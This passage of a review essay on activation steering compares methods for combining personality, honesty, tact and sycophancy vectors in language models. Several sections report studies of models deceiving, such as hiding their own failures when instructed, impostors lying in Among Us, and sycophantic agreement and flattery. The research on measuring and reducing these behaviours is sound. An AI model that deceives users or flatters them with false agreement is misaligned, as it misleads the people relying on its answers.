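where J(h) is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes at the first layer affect the second. The penalty now acts on w·J(h)u instead of w·u. J(h) depends on the text, so the same extraversion vector may arrive as a somewhat different change in each sentence. One probe can't easily be orthogonal to all these changes, and training finds a compromise.

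The residual stream carries u forward and the layers in between add their response r, so J(h)u = u + r. The probe is insensitive to the shift when w·u and w·r cancel, even if w and u are not orthogonal. Hoppe and colleagues found much lower cosines between their adaptively trained vectors than between independently trained ones, but those cosines compare vectors from different layers, so they are only a rough guide to interference.

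*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives direct evidence that an added shift persists through later layers. A shift at layer 16 still had a smooth, measurable effect on activations at layers 20 to 31. Little of this effect carried over to the next token, which is a reason to add the vector at every token.

### The three-trait test

The main test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a target profile of high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. The model answered items from a 44-item Big Five questionnaire in free text, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The untreated probes in the table were trained separately on unsteered activations.

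| Setting | Extraversion (goal: high) | Neuroticism (goal: high) | Agreeableness (goal: low) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Untreated probes | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The untreated probes moved extraversion and neuroticism less than a fifth as far as the adaptive ones did, and agreeableness 28% as far. They also raised perplexity by 173%, compared with 46% for the adaptive probes. Accuracy on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, two general benchmarks, barely changed in any setting.

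Choosing layers at random removed most of the effect on the traits, and extraversion moved in the wrong direction. Layer choice therefore mattered as much for the trait scores as adaptive training did. Perplexity stayed close to the full method's.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the untreated probes. Hoppe and colleagues looked for coefficients that strengthened a trait without raising perplexity by 50% or more, or lowering an F1 score for text quality by 25% or more. The adaptive combination is just within both limits, with a 46% rise in perplexity and a 23% drop in F1. The untreated combination is far outside them, so its coefficients were too large by the paper's own standard. Smaller coefficients might have produced better text, though perhaps even weaker traits.

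A plot of trait score against perplexity partly addresses this by showing that the adaptive method had the higher trait score at equal perplexity. But Hoppe and colleagues' conference poster describes the plot as a sweep of a single probe, so it may not compare complete three-trait profiles. The main plot of all five traits leaves out the untreated probes on the grounds that the text collapses before the traits move much. Their scores are in the table, so they could have been plotted, which would have shown any side effects on openness and conscientiousness.

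The table also has no rows for each adaptive vector used alone at the same coefficient, so we can't tell how much each trait weakened when the three were combined. The adaptive method clearly beat this untreated combination, but the traits may still have weakened one another.

### What may explain the improvement

Reducing the overlap between the vectors does not seem to be enough to keep perplexity low. At a coefficient of 1.5, perplexity was above 83 both with untreated vectors and with vectors orthogonalised after training, but 18.65 with adaptive training. This supports Hoppe and colleagues' view that the probes need to be trained on shifted activations.

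Another possibility is that the random shifts simply produce better steering vectors. A direction can separate two groups well even if the model doesn't use it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B. The probe trained without a penalty on large weights had the lowest prediction error on its training data. But when they copied one person's value along that probe's direction into another person's activations, the decade the model stated did not move towards the copied one, and the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe trained with a strong penalty predicted less accurately but reduced the error after copying to 7.1.

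Hoppe and colleagues already used a standard penalty on the weights, and the random shifts add another. A useful control would be to train the later probes with equally large shifts in random directions. If those probes combined just as well, the benefit would come from the extra penalty and not from preparing the probes for particular earlier traits.

Probes may also be a weak starting point. *Not Neurotic Enough!* (Sheta) found that adding activation vectors to small Llama models strengthened and weakened all five traits, whereas probe vectors gave partial control at best. *The Steerable Self*, a closely related study, also found probe steering unreliable, even though the probes peaked at the same layers as the difference-of-averages vectors. Adaptive training may therefore have fixed a problem that is less severe with the usual extraction method. A comparison with separately extracted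 difference-of-averages vectors, such as those in PERSONA, would help settle this.

### Adapters and prompts as baselines

Hoppe and colleagues also averaged three separately trained LoRA adapters. Extraversion fell by 0.12, agreeableness fell by 0.22, and conscientiousness, which was not a target, fell by 1.11. They suggest that conflicting weight changes partly cancelled each other. But uniform averaging reduces each adapter to a third of its trained strength even without conflicts, so this result is little evidence of how a sum with well-chosen coefficients would perform.

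Prompting hardly changed the profile either, which is surprising because Sun and colleagues controlled all five traits fairly well with prompts on a similar Llama model. The questionnaire instructions may have counteracted the personality prompt by telling the model to be honest about its "current internal state" and that it did not need to be extreme.

In this comparison, adaptive steering raised extraversion by 1.00 and neuroticism by 2.26, and lowered agreeableness by 1.22. The neuroticism change is almost twice the 1.22 reported in the main table for the same target profile, so the size of the effect evidently depends on details of the setup.

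### Short answers and few profiles

The model could generate at most 20 new tokens, or roughly one sentence. It described itself as "generally talkative, but not excessively so" without steering, and as "a chatty person" who could be too talkative with steering. Such answers can show a change in tone, but they're too short to show whether the model repeats itself, contradicts itself or loses the trait after several paragraphs.

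Some steered answers also drifted from the question. One answer to a question about having few artistic interests described being "a total diva" who always had to be the centre of attention. The judge still had to score this answer for openness. A dramatic style can therefore affect the scores of unsteered traits, and it may account for some of the rise in perplexity.

A check without a judge counted trait-associated words in responses to about 100 open-ended prompts per trait. As the coefficient rose from −2 to 2, extraversion markers increased by 31% and neuroticism markers by 41%. This is evidence that the vectors affect more than questionnaire answers, but the check tested them only one at a time.

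Hoppe and colleagues repeated the main profile on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and reported the same advantage over untreated steering. On Llama, they also tried two other profiles with the same probes. The table shows the change in each score, with the targeted traits in bold.

| Trait | High neuroticism, low conscientiousness, low openness | High extraversion, low openness, low conscientiousness |
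|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.00 | **+0.65** |
| Neuroticism | **+0.63** | +0.10 |
| Openness | **−0.90** | **−1.20** |
| Conscientiousness | **−0.77** | **−1.03** |
| Agreeableness | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Every targeted trait moved in the intended direction, and the other traits moved by at most 0.11. These are the paper's clearest figures on side effects, but they don't include perplexity scores or a comparison with untreated probes. The unsteered neuroticism score was 2.62 here and 2.88 in the main test, so differences of about a quarter of a point between tests may mean little.

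### Training order and the number of traits

The first probe trains without any shifts, while the fifth must be insensitive to four earlier vectors. A trait that overlaps with several others might therefore lose more of its signal if its probe trains last. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters but don't compare different orders. They also note that adding a trait means retraining the probes that come after it. Retraining a logistic regression takes little computation, but the vectors are less interchangeable than PERSONA's, which don't depend on one another.

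Hoppe and colleagues also expect the safe strength of each trait to fall as more traits are added, because the residual stream can take only a limited amount of change. As a rough guide, if the vectors are orthogonal and the total change must stay the same size, three traits can each have 58% of the strength available to one, and five traits 45%. Each of the three profiles they scored on Llama steers only three traits, so they have not shown how well steering all five at once would work.

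## Honesty, tact and sycophancy as separate directions

PERSONA and Sequential Adaptive Steering combine Big Five traits, which seldom conflict within a single sentence, but honesty and tact can seem to conflict whenever the truth is unwelcome. Whether they actually conflict depends partly on how one defines them.

### One reply in four versions

A reply is honest if its content reflects what the model believes and includes everything the user needs to know. It is tactful if its wording avoids unnecessary hurt, for instance by acknowledging what went well and not blaming the user.

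Suppose a user asks whether a business plan for a café is ready to show to a bank. The model has noticed that the plan leaves out rent, and that the café would lose money once rent is included.

| | Tactful | Not tactful |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "The menu and opening hours are well thought out. The rent is missing, though, and with it the café loses money, so I'd fix that before you see the bank." | "You forgot the rent. With it, the café loses money. Don't show this to a bank." |
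| Dishonest | "You've put a lot of care into this, and it's ready for the bank." | "It's ready. Stop fussing and send it." |

The two honest replies give the user the same information, so a judge that checks only whether the reply mentions the rent can't distinguish them. If the judge scores only politeness, it might score the tactful lie higher than the blunt truth.

Tact starts to conflict with honesty when it softens the claim itself. "You might want to double-check the rent" is gentler still, but the user may not realise that the café would lose money. Some measures of politeness give this kind of vagueness a higher score. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) steers politeness by adjusting the scores of possible next tokens, and its rubric counts hedges and indirectness as signs of politeness, along with gratitude and apologies.

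The training examples can also create a conflict that the model itself doesn't have. Let H be the change in activations that comes with honesty and T the change that comes with tact, and assume that the two simply add. If 80% of the honest examples are blunt and 80% of the dishonest ones are tactful, the difference between the two averages is

H + (0.2 − 0.8)T = H − 0.6T.

Steering with this vector makes the model blunter even if the honesty and tact directions are orthogonal. If all four versions (honest and tactful, honest and blunt, dishonest and tactful, dishonest and blunt) appear equally often, the tact direction cancels and only the honesty direction remains.

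### A single honesty direction

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) extracted one honesty direction from 50 scenarios. In each scenario, the system prompt assigns the model a role and describes a specific failure the model made in that role, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Leaving out the failure counts as dishonesty.

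A logistic regression probe, trained on the average activations of the answers, supplies a unit vector u and a boundary m. For each token, the projection ρ = h·u measures how far the activation h lies along the honesty direction. Unlike ordinary steering, the two projection-aware methods change only tokens with ρ < m:

target method: h ← h + (s − ρ)u

mirror method: h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)u

The target method moves all these tokens to the same position s on the honest side. At α = 1, the mirror method reflects each token across the boundary, so a token just below the boundary hardly moves. The table shows the new positions for invented values of m = 2 and s = 6, with ordinary steering adding 4.

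| Original position | Ordinary steering | Target method | Mirror method, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 5.9 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Herbster and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3.3-70B, which is much larger than the models in most composition experiments. The first results column below shows a judge's honesty scores, from 0 to 100, for the model with a system prompt instructing it to hide its failure. The MASK benchmark checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

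| Method | Honesty about failures | Honest on MASK | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Ordinary steering | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target method | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror method | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

With an honest system prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 on the failure scenarios, so steering closed between 55% and 77% of the gap to that score. The target method did best on MASK but lost 16 points on MMLU. On this model, many tokens in ordinary questions fall below the honesty boundary, and the target method moves them all the way to s. The mirror method moves such tokens less and lost about 3 points on MMLU.

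The same vector also worked when the model had another reason to lie. In the game Among Us, two impostors try to deceive the crewmates. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues argue that the methods preserve capability, so the impostors became more honest rather than worse at the game. The MMLU results support this for the mirror method but make the target method's 95% harder to interpret. The vector also raised the MASK score of a copy of the model from 46.2% to 79.4%, after further training on risky financial data had made that copy less honest.

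Much of the effect in the failure scenarios depends on steering the prompt as well as the answer. When the researchers steered only the answer's tokens, the target method's score fell from 77 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deceive before the model starts writing. A café owner who hopes for praise gives no such instruction, so the vector might have less effect in that case.

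Herbster and colleagues did not measure tact. Their honesty judge compared each answer with the facts it should have disclosed, and their coherence judge rated fluency, structure, grammar and relevance. The two honest replies about the café would therefore score about the same. They also extracted a compassion vector from replies to people in distress, and steering with it raised the compassion score from 25 to between 71 and 78 when the prompt asked for dismissive replies. They had vectors and judges for both honesty and compassion in the same model, but they didn't report compassion scores under honesty steering or apply the two vectors together.

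### MAT-Steer: a vector and a gate for each attribute

If an honesty vector and a tact vector mostly act on different tokens, they have fewer chances to interfere. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, built a method called MAT-Steer on this idea. It learns a vector θ_t and a gate G_t for each attribute t. For an activation a at the chosen layer,

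a ← a + Σ_t G_t(a) θ_t, where G_t(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_t·a + b_t)).

The gate multiplies the vector by a value between 0 and 1 before it is added. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should be high at "harmed" and close to 0 at "the". After adding the vectors, MAT-Steer rescales the activation to its original length.

All the vectors and gates train together on examples of desirable and undesirable answers. The loss has four terms:

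- The matching term makes the steered activations of undesirable answers resemble those of desirable ones. It uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions, including their spread, and doesn't need a good and a bad answer to the same question.
- The preservation term adds up G² over the desirable examples, which keeps the gates nearly closed where the model needs no correction.
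- The sparsity term adds up |G| over the undesirable examples, so a gate opens only where it helps enough to justify the cost.
- The orthogonality term adds up the squared cosine between every pair of vectors. Cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 cost the same.

For question answering, Nguyen and colleagues gave the preservation and sparsity terms a weight of 0.9 and the orthogonality term a weight of 0.1.

The sparsity term limits the total amount of steering but doesn't prevent two vectors from acting on the same token, since two gates at 0.5 add the same penalty as one at 1. When both vectors act, each reduces the other's contribution even if they are orthogonal, because the final rescaling fixes the length of the result.

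The main tests measured accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers truthfulness, ToxiGen covers toxicity and BBQ covers social bias. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Separate LoRA adapters, merged | 53.3 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| Separate LoRA adapters with a router | 55.1 | 55.0 | 56.8 |
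| Fine-tuning on preferences (DPO) | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LITO, another steering method | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

MAT-Steer improved all three attributes and beat every baseline, and the pattern was the same on Qwen2.5-7B. With only 10% of the training data, it scored 60.1 on TruthfulQA, higher than both fine-tuning methods scored with all the data.

In a writing test based on the HelpSteer dataset, GPT-4 scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. MAT-Steer had the higher average score in 74% of comparisons with merged adapters and 56% of those with LITO. In these averages, a gain in verbosity could offset a loss in correctness.

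The ablations show what each part contributes to truthfulness:

| Version | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9 |
| Matching term only | 53.8 |
| Matching and orthogonality | 54.4 |
| Matching and preservation | 55.5 |
| Matching and sparsity | 56.7 |
| All four terms, no rescaling | 59.9 |
| Full MAT-Steer | 61.9 |

Sparsity helped most and orthogonality least. But the orthogonality term is meant to keep the attributes from interfering with one another, and a truthfulness score alone can't show whether it protects the other two. Nguyen and colleagues also report that their gates work better than steering all tokens, the last token or random tokens. That comparison is unreliable because its unsteered scores exactly match those of Qwen2.5-7B, while the MAT-Steer scores come from Llama.

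Ogasawara and colleagues tried to replicate MAT-Steer but could not fully reproduce its data split or adapt its code. Their unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 89.0 on ToxiGen, so their absolute scores are not comparable with those reported for MAT-Steer. Their simpler method moves each activation to a chosen position along each trait vector, without learned gates. It gained 21 points on TruthfulQA, 7 on ToxiGen and 12.5 on BBQ. Making the vectors orthogonal reduced these gains to 15.5, 6 and 10 points.

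MAT-Steer is good evidence that one set of vectors can improve several attributes, but weaker evidence about honesty and tact. TruthfulQA tests whether an answer is true, not whether the model says what it believes, and a reply can be blunt without being toxic. The three benchmarks also use different questions, so no answer is scored for both truthfulness and toxicity. Nguyen and colleagues don't compare the joint system with each vector trained and used alone, a comparison that would show how much the attributes weaken one another.

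### Sycophancy as a sum of traits

The tactful lie about the café is sycophantic. If sycophancy consists of simpler traits, a developer could remove the ones that distort the truth and keep the ones that make a reply pleasant. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose writing its vector as a weighted sum of trait vectors, for example

sycophancy ≈ agreeableness − conscientiousness.

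The traits come from HEXACO, a personality model that adds honesty-humility to five traits resembling the Big Five. Jain and colleagues also propose five recipes made from sub-traits. One adds flexibility and sentimentality and subtracts inquisitiveness, and they predict that removing this combination would lead to more polite disagreement. Another adds social self-esteem and patience and subtracts modesty, and they predict that removing it would make disagreement more direct and possibly blunt. If both predictions are right, the choice of recipe determines whether a less sycophantic model remains tactful.

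Jain and colleagues have measured only the cosines between a sycophancy vector and the six broad trait vectors, in four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They list the sub-trait vectors, the weighted sums and all steering tests as future work.

Sycophancy aligned most strongly with extraversion and had little or no correlation with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. The weak or absent correlation with conscientiousness is evidence against the example formula. The researchers also found a notable correlation with honesty-humility, although people who score high on that trait are expected to avoid flattery. They suggest that modesty amplifies sycophancy, even though their recipe subtracts modesty.

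Cosines with single traits don't provide the weights either, because the trait vectors may overlap. Suppose that sycophancy has a cosine of 0.6 with extraversion and 0.3 with agreeableness, and that these two traits have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. For unit vectors, the best weights solve

w_E + 0.5w_A = 0.6 and 0.5w_E + w_A = 0.3,

which gives w_E = 0.6 and w_A = 0. Agreeableness adds nothing here, because extraversion already accounts for its whole correlation with sycophancy. The best sum captures only 0.6² = 36% of the sycophancy vector's squared length, and the other 64% lies outside both traits. Jain and colleagues would need the cosines between the traits to do this calculation, and steering tests to find out whether the sum changes behaviour.

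*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that human ratings also link sycophancy to extraversion, along with empathy and agreeableness. It used the ratings to divide sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People viewed obsequiousness negatively but excitement positively, so removing all three would also remove something users like.

### Steering agreement and praise separately

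*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy by behaviour instead of by trait. It distinguishes sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, where the model repeats a true one, and from exaggerated praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, answering 5 is sycophantic agreement, and calling the user brilliant is exaggerated praise, whatever answer the model gives.

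Their examples varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently, which avoids the kind of lopsided training data that can mix tact into an honesty vector. They included only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user made no claim, so that ignorance would not look like sycophancy.

In Qwen3-30B, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30. The same intervention could therefore suppress all agreement in an early layer but mainly sycophantic agreement near layer 25. The praise vector's cosine similarity with either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

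The table shows the effects of steering one behaviour at a time. The figures are changes in percentage points, averaged over layers. The last column gives the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours.

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
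| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Agreement and praise can therefore be steered separately, with very little effect on each other in the Qwen models but more in Llama. In Llama, steering praise shifted one of the agreement rates by 7.9 points, more than the sycophantic agreement vector shifted its target. Each vector still worked selectively after the researchers removed the directions of the other two behaviours.

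The effects were smaller on harder questions. On a version of TruthfulQA where users suggest answers, subtracting the sycophantic agreement vector lowered Qwen3-30B's rate of agreement with misinformation from 49.8% to 45.3%. Genuine agreement changed by only 0.2 points. The praise vector had almost no effect on either kind of agreement.

Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise by making the model complete "you are ..." with one adjective and classifying the result. This test shows whether the vector makes the model praise people, but not how a full reply would combine praise with a correction. They also didn't apply two vectors at once, for example to reduce false agreement while keeping praise.

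Praise for a person is also easier to separate from facts than praise for their work. The follow-up paper *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most of the excessive praise is about the outcome, which suggests that models often exaggerate the quality of what users have made. If the café plan is bad, calling it excellent is both flattery and a false answer. A low cosine between the directions for "you are brilliant" and for agreement about arithmetic is little evidence that flattery and factual agreement are separate in such cases.

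The choice of measure also matters when evaluating methods that reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a vector extracted for sycophancy with ready-made vectors for critical and conformist roles, and finds that the role vectors can rival the targeted one. It measures how much the model prefers the agreeing answer, so a model steered toward a devil's advocate role could score well and still be needlessly harsh.

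### Politeness, warmth and the closest measured pair

Few vectors exist for tact. Chen, Arditi and colleagues' extraction method covers politeness, and *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) amplifies selected neurons to switch text between polite and impolite, a task it describes as little explored. Both target politeness in general, and neither tests whether the model can deliver bad news kindly.

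A higher politeness score alone would not show that a vector controls tact. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) made one vector for judging acts by rules and another for judging them by their effects on welfare. Each vector moved the scores for both frameworks alike, because the two vectors shared most of their direction. Prompts, by contrast, raised the intended framework's score and lowered the other's. Xu and Sun recommend testing a vector against its closest competitors, which for tact would include flattery and vagueness. A useful tact vector should make the café reply kinder without removing the warning about rent.

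No published study has steered honesty and tact together. Ogasawara and colleagues measured the closest pair, warmth and sycophancy. They wanted a model that could support a patient without simply agreeing. Each score below is the percentage of two-choice questions where the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
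| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both | 51.5 | 30.0 |

The combination kept 86% of the reduction in sycophancy but recovered little of the lost warmth. The café owner would probably get a franker but colder answer from this model.

The training examples may be partly responsible. Ogasawara and colleagues found that some examples meant to show only warmth or only sycophancy showed both, and that hardly any were warm without being sycophantic. Honest, tactful replies belong to this last group. Examples covering all four combinations of warmth and sycophancy might give vectors that interfere less, as Vennemeyer and colleagues' design did for agreement and praise.

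Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that warmth can make models less accurate, but their results differ on how much of the decline warmth itself causes. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11.0 points when users stated a belief. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) trained control models on the same conversations without the warm rewriting. Much of the decline remained, so that part came from the change in training data rather than the warmth. But reinforcement learning for empathy still weakened factual recall and honesty about beliefs. A tone that adapted to the task did better on honesty and sycophancy, while explicit warmth training improved empathy more consistently.

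## What happens when trait vectors are forced to be orthogonal

When Ogasawara and colleagues steered a model away from sycophancy, it also lost much of its warmth. The vectors for the two traits point in similar directions. Adjusting them until their cosine is zero is an obvious remedy and easy to calculate exactly, but it changes the model's behaviour much less than it changes the vectors.

### Gram–Schmidt and Löwdin on the same pair

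Suppose the vectors for openness (u) and extraversion (v) each have length 1 and have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each other. In two dimensions, we can write them as u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8).

Gram–Schmidt keeps the first vector and removes its direction from the second:

v′ = v − (v · u)u = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8).

Rescaling v′ to length 1 gives (0, 1). The result depends on which vector we start with. If we start with extraversion instead, v stays as it is and u becomes (0.8, −0.6). In a longer list, each vector loses its components along all the vectors before it, so the last one may change a lot.

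Löwdin's symmetric method changes all the vectors at once. It puts their cosines into a matrix G, stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix D, and computes

D′ = G^(−1/2) D.

For our pair, this gives u′ = 1.19u − 0.40v = (0.95, −0.32) and v′ = 1.19v − 0.40u = (0.32, 0.95). Each vector turns by 18 degrees, regardless of which comes first.

The new vectors are orthogonal to each other, but not always to the other trait's original direction. If the model uses the original directions, side effects remain even before later layers process the change. The table shows how far each vector pushes along the two original directions.

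| Method | Openness vector: push on openness, extraversion | Extraversion vector: push on extraversion, openness |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00, 0.60 | 1.00, 0.60 |
| Gram–Schmidt, openness first | 1.00, 0.60 | 0.80, 0 |
| Gram–Schmidt, extraversion first | 0.80, 0 | 1.00, 0.60 |
| Löwdin | 0.95, 0.32 | 0.95, 0.32 |

Gram–Schmidt removes one of the two side effects, and Löwdin roughly halves both. Removing both within the plane of u and v requires the vectors u − 0.6v and v − 0.6u, which have a cosine of −0.6 with each other. So no pair of vectors in that plane can be both orthogonal to each other and free of side effects. Adding suitable components from outside the plane would make such a pair possible, but neither method does this.

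### Big Five vectors before and after

Bhandari and colleagues tested orthogonalisation on Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, using the steering method from their earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. The method computes a direction for each trait at every layer, from 5,000 texts showing the high end of the trait and 5,000 showing the low end, and blends these directions into a single vector.

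The method then chooses two layers. The first is fixed across prompts and is the layer where adding a tiny amount of the vector changes next-token probabilities most on neutral prompts. The second is the layer that responds most strongly to the current prompt. The method adds the vector at both layers, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. On Llama, trait scores on a scale from 1 to 5 differed by an average of 2.64 between steering up and steering down, compared with 1.47 using the fixed layer alone and 0.98 using the prompt's layer alone.

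The original vectors overlapped considerably. The cosine between openness and extraversion was 0.68, and neuroticism had cosines between −0.41 and −0.55 with the other four traits. Bhandari and colleagues compared these vectors with five altered sets, steering one trait at a time. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to Big Five interview questions on all five traits. The table shows the Llama scores when steering up minus the scores when steering down, so the largest possible difference is 4.

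| Steered trait | Its own change, original | Its own change, Löwdin | Largest change in another trait, original | Largest change in another trait, Löwdin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 2.9 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
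| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

With the original vectors, the largest side effect was on average as big as the intended effect. Orthogonalising the vectors with Löwdin's method reduced this average side effect only from 3.1 to 2.9 on Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 on Ministral. Llama's orthogonalised openness vector still raised extraversion by 3.0, slightly more than it raised openness.

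The other four sets did not solve the problem either. One came from a softer version of Löwdin's method and one from Gram–Schmidt. The last two changed only pairs with an absolute cosine above 0.5, removing either all or half of the overlap. The averages below are for Llama and use absolute values.

| Method | Largest cosine left | Change in the steered trait | Change in each other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
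| Soft Löwdin | 0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Gram–Schmidt | 0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| All overlap removed from close pairs | 0.47 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Half the overlap removed from close pairs | 0.53 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Löwdin | 0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The soft version apparently made the vectors fully orthogonal, because its cosines were also zero and its vectors kept the same share of the originals, between 0.83 and 0.94. If the two Löwdin sets were identical, the differences between their scores, up to 0.25 on Llama, show how much the results vary by chance. The drop in openness from 3.1 to 2.9 is within that range.

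Gram–Schmidt had the smallest side effects, but it also reversed conscientiousness and extraversion on Llama. Steering conscientiousness up, for example, lowered it by 3.0. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the reversals to the order of the vectors, but Gram–Schmidt itself can't reverse a vector, because what remains after the subtraction never points against the original. A more likely cause is the QR decomposition they used to compute it, since standard QR software can return a vector with its sign flipped. One of their vectors had a cosine of exactly −1.00 with its original, which is consistent with this. Correcting the signs would restore both traits at full strength and keep the smaller side effects. On Ministral, Gram–Schmidt's side effects were only slightly smaller than Löwdin's, at 1.6 against 1.7.

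### Fluency and steering strength

Bhandari and colleagues also found that all the altered vectors reduced fluency, which a judge scored from 1 to 5. For openness, it fell from 5.0 to between 4.1 and 4.4 when steering up, and from 3.8 to between 2.8 and 3.2 when steering down. For extraversion, it fell from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering up and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering down. The researchers conclude that orthogonalisation removes shared components that the model needs to write fluently.

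The comparison is weak because the higher scores come from the earlier paper, which steered openness much less strongly (a change of 1.2 instead of about 3), and stronger steering usually makes text worse. Removing half the overlap from close pairs also reduced fluency for openness as much as removing all the overlap between all traits, which would be odd if the lost overlap were the cause. The extraversion result is better evidence, since the two papers steered that trait equally strongly.

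The same group's two papers also report different effects on steering strength. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, strict orthogonality led to a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", so the researchers orthogonalised only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. The paper gives no figures for the drop. In the later experiments, vectors orthogonalised with Löwdin's method changed their own traits as much, on average, as the original vectors did. The earlier paper may have used a method that altered some vectors more. For example, removing all the overlap from close pairs left one Llama vector with a cosine of only 0.63 with its original, while Löwdin's method kept every vector above 0.8.

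### Effective rank can hide a strong overlap

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, compares trait vectors from three personality frameworks in three model families. The Big Five and MBTI vectors had an effective rank of 97 to 99%, while vectors from an ad hoc list of traits had 85%. The paper concludes that independence depends mainly on the framework, not the model. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization removed the remaining overlap between vectors but barely changed the models' behaviour.

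Effective rank measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. The usual definition starts from a list of positive numbers that describe this spread and divides them by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ).

Five orthogonal vectors of length 1 have equal shares, so their effective rank is 5, or 100%, while five copies of one vector have an effective rank of 1, or 20%. The shares can be computed from either the eigenvalues of the cosine matrix G or the singular values of D, which are the square roots of those eigenvalues. Using the singular values gives a higher score because taking square roots makes the shares more equal.

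Suppose one pair of the five trait vectors has a cosine of 0.5 and all other pairs are orthogonal. The eigenvalues are 1.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, so their shares of the total are 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The effective rank is 4.75, or 95% of the maximum of 5. Using singular values instead of eigenvalues gives 4.93, or 99%. The last row of the table uses the ten cosines from *Activation-Space Personality Steering*.

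| Five vectors of length 1 | From eigenvalues | From singular values |
|---|---|---|
| One pair at cosine 0.5 | 95% | 99% |
| One pair at cosine 0.75 | 88% | 96% |
| Big Five vectors with an average cosine of 0.39 in size | 73% | 92% |

A score of 97 to 99% rules out large overlaps between trait vectors if it comes from eigenvalues, but not if it comes from singular values. Users also can't identify which pair to avoid from a single percentage.

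The personality framework probably doesn't determine whether trait vectors are independent. The Big Five vectors in PERSONA have cosines of up to 0.75, while those in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* are nearly orthogonal. Both papers use the Big Five, so the extraction method or the model must make a large difference.

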